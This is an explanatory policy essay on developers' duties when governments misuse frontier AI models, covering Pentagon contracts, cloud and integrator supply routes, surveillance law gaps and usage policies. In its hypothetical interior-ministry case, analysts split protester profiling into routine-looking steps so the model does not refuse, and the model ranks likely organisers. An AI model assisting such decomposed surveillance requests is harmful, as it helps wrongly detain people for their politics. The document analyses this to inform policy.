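# What AI developers owe when governments misuse their models

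## How governments obtain and use frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Frontier developers, the companies that train and supply these models, sell to businesses, consumers and, increasingly, governments. Public bodies use the models for office work, intelligence analysis, policing and military planning. The same abilities can be used for surveillance and coercion. People disagree about what a developer owes those harmed by such use. Part of the disagreement depends on who runs the model, who can see what officials type into it, and who can cut off their access.

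The best-documented buyer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to military intelligence, and all four contracts provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. The Pentagon also runs an AI portal for its staff, GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Two months later, the Pentagon was opening ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The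 Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

Much government use is far more routine. The British government's Consult tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, sorts replies to public consultations. Even so, Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* criticizes how little the public can learn about how such systems store and process personal data. More is known about American government use because federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses and lawsuits have made contracts public.

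### What comes with the model

Developers protect their models against misuse. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection for Claude. First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Second, separate software monitors activity on the commercial version and can sometimes intervene when it detects something harmful. Third, a usage policy sets out the developer's published rules on what its models may not be used for. Customers accept this policy as a term of their contract, and a developer can change it for one government client through a "tailored exception".

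Governments have legitimate reasons to want models that differ from the commercial versions. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

But the protections can thin out on the way to a government system. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The monitoring software there gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. The court described the usage policy in that setting as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of what the Pentagon did. (The two later fell out over the limits.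 By September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move its classified work to other models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.)

### Four routes of supply

An agency can buy from the developer, rent the model from a cloud provider, buy a product from an integrator (a company that builds someone else's model into its own software), or download a model that its developer has published. The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

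| Route | Who can see prompts | Who can change the model | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, developer runs the model | The agency, and the developer as far as the contract allows | The developer | The developer |
| Cloud provider | The agency, and the provider under its retention terms | The developer, by delivering a new version for the provider to install | The provider; the developer only through its contract with the provider |
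| Integrator | The agency, often the integrator, and any cloud provider underneath | The integrator can swap models and rewrite their instructions | The integrator, or the company that runs the model for it |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone with a copy | Nobody outside the agency, if it runs its own copy |

A direct contract can leave the developer with a good deal of control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment on classified networks in which the model runs only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates. The stack includes classifiers, programs that sort traffic and flag forbidden uses, and OpenAI can update them. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and the company can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify for itself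 that the department respects the limits, but outsiders have little information to check that claim against. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified systems in May 2026, and US Senator Warren (2026) complained in a letter that it had provided virtually no details of the contracts.

A developer's control over a deployed model depends more on who operates the computers than on whether the developer has a direct contract with the government. Anthropic had one of the Pentagon's $200 million agreements, but according to the evidence before the California district court, its part in deployment ended when it handed over the model. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the installed copy, or shut it down. To change anything, it had to train a replacement, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon would test before use.

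Cloud providers rent out models from many developers alongside storage and computing power. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a guide to Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither logs nor prompts. For certain recent Claude models, AWS's *Data retention* allows Amazon to keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have its own staff review them. Anthropic imposes this condition but does not receive the material. An earlier version of *Data retention* provided for sharing prompts with developers, so their lack of access through Bedrock is at least partly a commercial choice. The cloud provider also has the power to cut a customer off. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, customers can lose access to OpenAI's models for severe or recurring abuse, according to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*.

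A developer may know less about how a government uses its model when the government gets it through an integrator. The main example is Palantir, which sells data analysis software to police forces, armies and intelligence agencies. According to Scientific American, Claude became available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform cleared for material up to "secret". The integrator decides which records and instructions the model receives, and the official using it may not know whose model it is. After a US military raid in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Anthropic's technology. Live Science's *Anthropic collides with the Pentagon over AI safety* reports that the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it signalled disapproval.

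An agency can use an open-weight model without involving its developer. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines or retrain it, including to remove its refusals. Reflection, a start-up that makes open models, was among the companies that signed up for the Pentagon's classified networks in May 2026, DW reported. An agency might pay such a company for support, but it would not need the company's permission to keep using the model.

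*A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), by BSR, a consultancy that advises large companies, concludes that the businesses closest to a use of AI may be best placed to spot its risks. They may lack the money or skill to address those risks, however, so they need help from companies further up the supply chain. This reasoning fits a small firm with a faulty chatbot better than it fits a security ministry, which may itself be doing the harm. The next party up the chain is then a cloud provider or integrator with a financial interest in keeping its contract.

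### What a language model adds to surveillance

States have long collected more phone records, intercepted messages, camera footage and informants' tips than they could review, and the number of analysts has limited how many people an agency can examine closely. Language models loosen that limit. An analyst can have a model extract the names, places and dates from a million documents in mixed formats and languages, match the entries that seem to concern the same person, and then sort the people by any criterion the analyst can state in a sentence. Older software could do parts of this with tidy databases, but free text was the obstacle, and most of what people write about their politics, friends and plans is free text.

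US agencies may lawfully buy personal data in bulk from commercial brokers, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune for *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). These purchases matter much more once AI can go through all the data. Anthropic made a similar argument to the Pentagon, that AI makes possible forms of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". Models also make mistakes and can reproduce biases from their training data, and an error in a ranked list can put the wrong person near the top.

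Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses AI for this kind of extracting and sorting in two ways, both through Palantir.

- ELITE finds people's addresses. In the entry for DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent, explains that language models extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, and that officers review the resulting leads before acting. ICE has used it since June 2025. 
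- A second tool handles tips from the public. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever its original language, and recommends a category for the case. It went live in May 2025.

DHS describes the models in both as "commercially available" and names no developer. It also decided that ELITE was not "high-impact", a label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. DHS reasoned that the tool only tidies addresses and that officers make the decisions. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* describes a wider role, in which ELITE attaches confidence scores to its information and helps ICE pick targets and direct its operations. Both accounts can be true if the language model does the extraction and other parts of the system do the scoring,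 though the extraction would still be a step toward an arrest.

These entries are a small sample. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS listed 238 AI uses for 2025, 86 of them in law enforcement, and that ICE's total nearly doubled in a year. Many of these are specialised tools such as face recognition, so not all of the growth is in frontier models. But the inventory covers only unclassified and non-sensitive uses, according to its *Glossary*. Evidence of classified use comes mostly from the companies' own statements. Anthropic said in February 2026 that national security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

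Critics worry most about governments monitoring political speech, but the evidence that frontier models are used for this is thinner. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) describes documents in which ICE planned to watch "all social media activities" in real time and sought contractors to write daily summaries of "negative references to ICE". The contractors' profiles of individuals can include locations and deleted messages, according to *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026). Wilkins mentions no language model, though one could write such summaries cheaply.

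### Clients and covert users

All the agencies so far are government clients, meaning public bodies that use a model under a contract, whether they bought it from the developer or through another company. A covert state user works for a state and opens an ordinary account without disclosing that connection. Anthropic says, for instance, that operators of cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party tried to abuse Claude, and that it shut the attacks down.

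Governments that use a model covertly hide who they are, but if they use the developer's own commercial service, their activity passes through all of its safeguards, and the developer can close the account without breaking a government contract. When a government is a client, someone in the supply chain knows who the customer is, but the developer may see nothing of what the customer does. A company's success in catching foreign hackers is therefore weak evidence that it would notice misuse by a ministry that pays for access.

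### The ministry example

A hypothetical case helps to compare the arguments about responsibility. The interior ministry of a country with regular elections and frequent street protests buys access to a frontier model from a cloud reseller. The order form lists the purpose as "document analysis". The country's law lets the ministry collect phone location records without a judge's approval.

After a month of demonstrations, analysts load phone locations, social media posts, and street camera logs. They ask the model to find posts that call people to a march, match their authors with phones that were present, and rank the matches by how likely each person is to be an organiser. They split the work into small steps that look like routine data handling, and the model does not refuse. The ministry sends the top of the list to the police, who detain some of the people on it, including a few who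 had only walked past.

The developer sold a standard model, did no special training for the ministry and sent no staff. Its usage policy forbids tracking people for their political activity, and the reseller included that policy with the contract. The developer knew the ministry was a customer because the reseller's sales reports named it, and it could have found press reports of earlier arrests of protesters if it had looked. It had no access to the prompts, which the cloud provider kept for 30 days and could have reviewed. As a condition of supplying police and security bodies, the developer could have required the provider to review their prompts and report any serious breach, but it did not. It learned about the list only when a newspaper published it.

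There are four main views of what the developer owes in a case like this. On the any-lawful-use view, a state's laws and courts decide what its ministries may do, and a supplier that obeys the law should not add rules of its own. Others hold that the developer should set limits and refuse certain uses even where they are legal, since it knows what its model can do and where it fails. A third view is based on human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for harm linked to its business. On this view, the developer should have investigated the ministry before the sale, kept checking afterwards, and used whatever influence it had to prevent or stop the abuse. On the most demanding view, a supplier that helps a government commit a serious wrong, with the state of mind the law requires, is an accomplice, and the victims can sue it.

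## The case for letting governments make any lawful use

On the any-lawful-use view, the most important fact about armies and ministries is that they are accountable. Elected governments decide when to use force and whom to watch, and voters, legislators and judges can hold them to account, but nobody elects a software supplier. Thayer (2026) defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Thayer was objecting to a ruling in favour of Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon two uses of Claude. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

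Supporters also argue that a supplier lacks the facts to judge an operation. A request to map a building's entrances could come before a hostage rescue or an unlawful raid, and the information that would show which is usually secret. The developer may not even see the request, as the evidence about Claude's use at the Pentagon showed. A company can avoid judging individual operations by writing general rules in advance, but somebody still has to decide which cases a rule covers. For example, ranking the people at a riot might be political surveillance or an ordinary criminal investigation.

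Another worry is that a critical tool could fail because its maker objects to its use. Since June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has required US national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for keeping the system's use within the law. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

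These arguments support different rules. The worry about failure is a good reason to forbid a supplier from cutting off a model mid-mission, and to require long notice and a second supplier. It is a weaker reason to forbid limits that both sides agree to at the start. If a company may decline a whole contract, as Thayer accepts, it is hard to see why it may not decline part of one, provided the agency knows this before signing and can buy the missing part elsewhere. The best reply is that few companies make frontier models and agencies come to depend on them, so a limit that looked harmless at signing may later hinder a use neither side foresaw. Thayer argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

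### From directive to contract

The Department of War (2026), as the current administration calls the Pentagon, set out its AI strategy in a memo of January 9. According to the passages in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, the memo requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also gave the undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI has to meet only the legal standard for force in general, with no stricter one for machines.

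The department had not published the standard clause when LexBlog described the plan. In May, seven companies accepted any-lawful-use terms for classified work, according to Claw Times, a small site relaying a report in The Guardian.

Civilian agencies nearly adopted the same rule, then drew back. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that much of the federal government buys through, released a draft clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not have refused a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though the supplier would not have had to retrain the model. On a plain reading, a company would have had to switch off a filter that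 enforced its usage policy but could have kept refusals the model had learned in training. The draft also barred suppliers' staff from reading government data except where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. This would have protected confidential information but also made misuse harder to notice.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that industry objected and that the June revision dropped both terms. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. GSA issued its final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the changes since June, and a return to "any lawful purpose" is not among them, which suggests that the narrower licence survived.

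The final clause overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. How the agency describes particular work will probably determine whether a ban on political profiling conflicts with a licence for that work.

Control over use can also become control over what a model says. The final clause requires suppliers to make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) that the clause was much better than the earlier drafts, but an official could still use this wording to "force the hand of a vendor".

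### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

The fullest public example of an any-lawful-use contract is OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI published parts of it on February 28, 2026, and added to them on March 2. The company says it will not let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract first allows "all lawful purposes" and then qualifies that permission.

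| Subject | Published limit | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them | Where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model will not take over decisions that need a human's approval | Where the same rules require that approval |
| Private information about US persons | No "unconstrained monitoring" | As consistent with the surveillance laws that the contract cites |
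| Domestic law enforcement | No use for it | Except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit it |
| Domestic surveillance (added March 2) | No deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data | US persons and nationals only |

The February terms mostly restate the law. For intelligence work they cite the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and the National Security Act of 1947, which set up the modern intelligence system. They also cite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which requires a special court's approval for much wiretapping inside the country, and Executive Order 12333, the president's general rules for intelligence agencies. The terms also cite the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts using the military to enforce civilian law. For weapons they cite Pentagon directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous systems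 to be tested and verified before deployment.

The March amendment goes further, because it names personal data that the government buys. OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance is not in the contract language OpenAI published. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave some room for monitoring Americans. An analyst who picks up Americans' messages while studying a foreign group could say the monitoring was not deliberate.

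OpenAI relies on more than the wording. It runs its own filters, places security-cleared engineers alongside the government, and refuses to supply a version with its guardrails off. It also refuses to put models on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field that runs a model locally, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a device. That argument is convincing for a drone that must work without a connection, but less so for a system that selects targets on a distant server and sends them to the weapon.

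Several outlets doubted the announcement. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof that the limits would hold, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about domestic surveillance "misleading at best". Tech Policy Press was puzzled that the Pentagon had accepted two red lines just after rejecting what appeared to be the same demands from Anthropic. The table suggests that the Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's version because a ban that covers only what the law already prohibits barely restricts the government further.

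OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that a later, looser rule would not loosen the contract. In the published excerpts, however, only Directive 3000.09 is cited with a date, January 25, 2023. The limit on weapons refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires, without a date. This soon mattered in practice, because the June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. OpenAI would presumably cite the 2023 version, and the department could answer that "Department policy" means the current one.

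OpenAI's filters are also hard to reconcile with the memorandum, which says that no company should have the power to prevent use. A filter that blocks a prompt prevents use of the system, at least for that prompt. Someone who holds the any-lawful-use view strictly should therefore object to OpenAI's agreement as well as to Anthropic's refusal.

### What US law leaves open

The view depends on the premise that the law already forbids the abuses people fear. American law is a fair test of that premise, since the OpenAI agreement relies on American law so heavily. Suppose a US agency wants to know who organises protests in an American city.

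In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant based on probable cause to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. But many apps also record locations, and data brokers buy and resell them. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 stops phone and internet companies from volunteering customers' records to the government, but it does not cover those brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it buys.

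The "data broker loophole" lets government agencies buy personal data without a warrant. In the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, John Peluso cites a 2022 report from the director of national intelligence as evidence that agencies already collect commercial data for intelligence. Huddleston (2026), in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, points out that these purchases include data on people with no connection to any investigation. Unlike a warrant, which has to describe the place to be searched, a single purchase can cover a whole city.

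Next, the agency combines records. Brokers often sell locations under a device number instead of a name, but a phone that spends every night at one address is easy to link to a name through property or voter records. The agency can then add public posts and photographs. Reading what people have made public is generally not a "search" under the Constitution, so the agency can collect each piece without a warrant. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices suggested that tracking someone's public movements for long enough could become a search, and *Carpenter* built on that idea. Courts have not settled how far it applies to files assembled from public and purchased records.

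The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share personal records and bars them from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include speech and peaceful protest. But the ban doesn't cover records within the scope of an authorised law enforcement activity, and agencies can exempt police and intelligence files from many of the Act's other rules. Census data has stronger protection. Huddleston uses that protection, along with a 2002 law on statistical records, as a model for preventing one agency from reusing what another collected for a different purpose.

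At this point, a language model could read the posts, match the people who wrote them to the phones and write a short profile of each person. An agency does not usually need a further warrant to analyse records it already holds lawfully. In the past, a shortage of analysts restricted this kind of analysis, which partly made up for the lack of a legal limit.

People outside the United States have much less protection. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search of a foreigner's property abroad. Under Section 702 of FISA, agencies can compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. A court approves the general procedures once a year. The collection includes messages between these foreigners and Americans, and agencies can later search it for an American's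 name. Much of the collection outside the country takes place under Executive Order 12333, without court approval. OpenAI's published ban on surveillance protects only US persons and nationals, so it would not stop the Pentagon from using the company's models to profile protesters in a foreign capital if the work had a foreign intelligence purpose.

American agencies still face legal limits. Police need probable cause to arrest someone, and the First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for their politics. But these limits are hard to enforce before anyone is punished. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who said that the Army's monitoring of civilian political activity had chilled their speech, because they could not show a more specific injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), it rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the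 plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted, or would soon intercept, their messages. Someone who never learns that the government has a profile of them has little chance of getting a judge to rule on it. In practice, an agency's own lawyers often make the final decision about whether a use is lawful.

The premise therefore holds for wiretaps and arrests, but not for much of the profiling that can happen between them. OpenAI's amendment supports this conclusion. On February 28 the company said that existing law, its safeguards and its contract would prevent mass surveillance of Americans. Two days later it added a ban on tracking Americans with purchased data. The ban is worded as a clarification "for the avoidance of doubt", but it would have been unnecessary if the statutes had been clear.

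The June memorandum does not close the gap, because its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" does not cover lawful profiling. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the ban as a change from the administration's earlier directives, which had no such restriction. The White House also included a standard provision that the memorandum creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government.

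### States whose own law authorises repression

Frontier developers also sell outside the United States, and in some countries the law itself is the problem. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 makes sex between people of the same sex punishable by life imprisonment. If Ugandan police used a model to identify gay men from seized chat logs, they would have a good case that this use was lawful, and a contract term allowing any lawful use would give the developer no ground to object.

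In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), who both advise companies on human rights, argue against the standard. One of their main objections is that a company that accepts it in Washington will find it harder to resist demands elsewhere, where abuses may be more likely. They also say that governments sometimes signal that they will not follow even their own laws, citing the Russian military's conduct in Ukraine. They want companies to look to international human rights law instead, as the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights recommend.

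A defender of the view could limit it to democracies, since the argument from authority depends on officials answering to voters. OpenAI, for example, defends its Pentagon work by saying that it believes strongly in democracy. This limit is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original position. Somebody now has to decide which governments are accountable enough. If the supplier decides, it is making the kind of political judgment that the view was meant to take away from it. If its home government decides, through sanctions and export controls, the supplier can still say that it simply obeys the law. But governments sell arms and technology to repressive allies, so these controls will protect only some people.

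Elections also guarantee little about any particular law. Democratic legislatures have passed broad surveillance powers, often in a hurry after an attack, and the people most affected may be foreigners or an unpopular minority with few votes. A defender can accept all this and still think a company with no voters at all is worse placed to decide.

### Leaving the gaps to legislatures

The natural reply to the evidence on surveillance law is that legislatures should fix the law. Huddleston, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, makes this case without taking the Pentagon's side. Huddleston thinks Congress, rather than officials or courts, should set the limits on AI surveillance and weapons. The proposals are for Congress to end bulk purchases from data brokers, reform Section 702, restrict what agencies do with data they already hold, and require warrants or similar approval for powerful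 surveillance tools. These rules would bind the government whichever company's model it used. In the Washington Examiner, Peluso also wants Congress to act, and suggests that the surest way to prevent mass surveillance is to keep the most sensitive data off the market.

A statute has advantages over a usage policy. It applies to every supplier, and to models that an agency runs on its own machines, where a developer's policy has little practical force. The public can read it, and a court can enforce it. A company can drop its policy whenever a rival offers the government easier terms.

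But Congress has found this hard to do. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not pass it. The same month, the House voted 212 to 212 on requiring a warrant to search Americans' messages in the Section 702 collection, so the requirement failed. Congress was considering the renewal of Section 702 again in the spring of 2026, and Huddleston urged members to use the renewal for reform.

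Legislators have passed narrower rules. Huddleston notes that the 2025 defence authorisation act included language to preserve "meaningful human control" over nuclear launch decisions, and that several states have limited police use of face recognition.

It is harder to say what the supplier should do in the meantime. A defender of any lawful use can say that Congress has known about data brokers for years and that a vote against reform is a democratic decision. On this view, a company that writes the defeated rule into its contracts overrides that decision. The argument is strong where legislators have debated a practice and chosen to allow it, but weaker where they have never considered it. Members who tolerated the purchase of location data in 2024 had seen little of what models can now do with it, so it is hard to treat their inaction as approval of those uses.

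A supplier's limit can be temporary. A company could decline to help with mass profiling until the legislature has considered the question, and say that it will follow the legislature's decision. This would address much of the complaint that private companies get a veto over lawful government uses. It would not satisfy an agency that believes it needs the tool now, or a company that thinks some uses would be wrong even if the legislature approved them.

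### The ministry's list

In the hypothetical case of the interior ministry, the any-lawful-use view starts with a presumption in the ministry's favour, because the country holds elections and its law allows the collection of phone locations. The contract would leave out the developer's rule against tracking people for their political activity, and the developer would have no duty to investigate the ministry's record or have anyone review its prompts. On this view, people whom the police wrongly detained should bring their case against the ministry and the police.

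That does not make the list lawful. The power to collect people's locations may not include the power to rank them by their part in a demonstration, and is even less likely to include the power to detain those who rank high. The country's constitution may protect assembly, and its criminal law presumably requires some evidence of an offence. An any-lawful-use term gives the ministry no right to break these rules. But at least until somebody sued, the developer would be relying on the ministry's own opinion of what the rules allow.

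The view also leaves the developer with some duties. If officials are to answer for what they do with a model, they need to know how it fails, so the developer should tell the ministry that matching posts to phones produces errors and that a rank is not evidence. The order form listed the purpose as "document analysis". Under a licence limited to the work in the order, like the one in GSA's June draft, ranking protesters would probably not be allowed, and the ministry would have to ask for it openly. A defender of elected authority has little reason to object to that, since it would put the decision on record for parliament and the courts to find.

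Part of the disagreement about the ministry is about facts that could be checked. One is whether a detained passer-by can go before a judge who can see how the police chose whom to hold and can order the list destroyed. If so, relying on the country's law gives victims a real, though late, remedy. If the ministry can keep its method secret, the accountability that justifies allowing any lawful use is missing in the case that needs it. Another is how often a supplier's limits have stopped a government from doing something both lawful and urgent. The argument about critical tools relies mostly on hypothetical cases, and a few documented ones would make it much stronger.

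Evidence could not settle other parts of the disagreement. Suppose the parliament debated the ministry's method, heard from the people detained, and voted to allow it. Some would say the developer should then supply the model or leave the market. Others would say the vote settles what the ministry may do but not what the developer may help it do.

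## The case for limits set by the developer

A developer that sets its own limits only has to hold that it should not help with some lawful uses of its model. It does not have to claim that it knows the law better than a government's lawyers do. Part of the case for such limits is that the developer trains and tests the model, so it usually learns where the model fails before any buyer does.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument when the Pentagon wanted Claude for every lawful use. In a statement quoted by Wittes (2026) in *The Situation*, he called frontier models too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. He did not rule out such weapons forever, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models reliable enough. His position resembles an aircraft maker's warning about maximum load. A general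 can decide to run the risk with soldiers under his command, but the civilians nearby have not agreed to it. The argument also applies to surveillance, since a developer can measure how often its model matches a post to the wrong phone, while an officer reading the finished list cannot. But it only justifies a limit until the model improves, and a model that never misidentified a protester would be a better tool for repression.

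Another argument is that the law does not yet address everything models can do, as the gaps around purchased data show. Tech Policy Press treats the Pentagon's position as evidence, since the Pentagon had little reason to resist a ban on domestic mass surveillance unless it thinks some of that surveillance is legal. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, but its July 2026 principles for national security work acknowledge that legal frameworks sometimes "may need to change before deployment is appropriate". Delaying deployment also leaves the legislature freer to decide which uses to allow, because agencies rarely give up a tool once they have built their routines around it.

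Finally, a seller may decline to take part. Wittes, who edits the national security site Lawfare, thinks a company is entitled to decide which uses it will sell its product for, and that a government that dislikes the terms can use a different product. A printer who turns down a leaflet has not banned it. This argument does not depend on the company being wiser than the government, and it still holds after the model improves or the legislature votes. It is also stronger for a model in the cloud than for most goods, because the developer or its cloud partner carries out every analysis the agency requests, which is more like lending the agency staff than selling it equipment. The argument's weakness, which Thayer's side stresses, is that a refusal starts to work like a ban when there are very few suppliers.

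### What the policies bar

The latest version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter. The table compares their public rules, without any exceptions made for particular customers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
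| Tracking | No tracking of a person without consent, live or from stored data | No monitoring or profiling with people's private or sensitive information without their authorization | No tracking or monitoring of people without consent |
| Biometric identification | No facial recognition to track people; no sorting of people by race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | No face databases without consent; no live remote identification in public places | No use of biometrics without consent where the law requires consent |
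| Predictive policing | Banned, along with suggesting whom to investigate, arrest or charge | No predicting of crime based solely on a person's traits or on profiling | No specific rule |
| Censorship | No finding of content to censor for a government | No specific rule, but a general ban on interfering with human rights | No specific rule |
| People protected | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Government customers | A contract may change the rules | Police, intelligence and national security uses need approval | No specific rule |

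Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed ban on tracking. It covers location, movements, online activity, communications and associations, and it extends to "analysis of previously collected data". Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, notes that this phrase is a new emphasis and that the ban now covers searching old logs to follow one person, just as it covers live tracking. This is probably the most important part of the ban for government customers, since they already hold so many records. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and says they draw on misuse the company saw over the past year, including surveillance.

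Anthropic also forbids customers to build or improve tools for the banned kinds of surveillance, or to score people's trustworthiness without telling them or getting their consent. It permits aggregated and anonymized analysis, and legal research by police and courts. Earlier versions of its usage policy listed exceptions for back-office police software. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company removed the list because it confused people, but still allowed the same uses.

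The boundary is odd in places because it seems to follow legal categories more than the amount of harm. A government may use Claude to recommend the outcome of an asylum claim, as long as a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the applicant learns that AI played a part, but it may not use Claude to recommend an arrest at all. Yet someone who loses an asylum case may well end up in detention.

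OpenAI's bans on biometrics and crime prediction closely resemble the prohibited practices in the European Union's AI Act and have similar gaps. A ban on "real-time" identification does not cover a face search through yesterday's footage. A ban on predictions based "solely" on traits or profiling does not cover one that also uses an arrest record. OpenAI's general privacy rule might prohibit both, but an agency could say that a statute authorizes them.

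The larger difference is that OpenAI requires its "review and approval" before customers use its services for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence work. OpenAI can also grant a partner exceptions to "certain restrictions" after considering the partner, the use and the safeguards. It lists the biometric rules under things customers may "never" do, but it is unclear whether an exception can override them. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), existing agreements continue to apply, along with any express permissions in them.

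The July principles show what OpenAI's reviewers should look for. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines to include "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, retaliation against people for the lawful exercise of their rights, and the fabrication of evidence. The rule protects a government's own population and anyone else within its jurisdiction, so it covers more people than OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which leaves out, for example, a foreign student in Texas. But the word "unauthorized" makes the definition depend partly on the law. A programme that a statute authorises and places some limits on may fall outside the definition, however many people it covers.

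Google's ban on tracking people without consent has no exemption for the police, but Google may make exceptions where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", and most security ministries would say that about their work. Google's AI principles used to include a pledge more clearly aimed at states, which was not to build technology for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed that pledge in February 2025.

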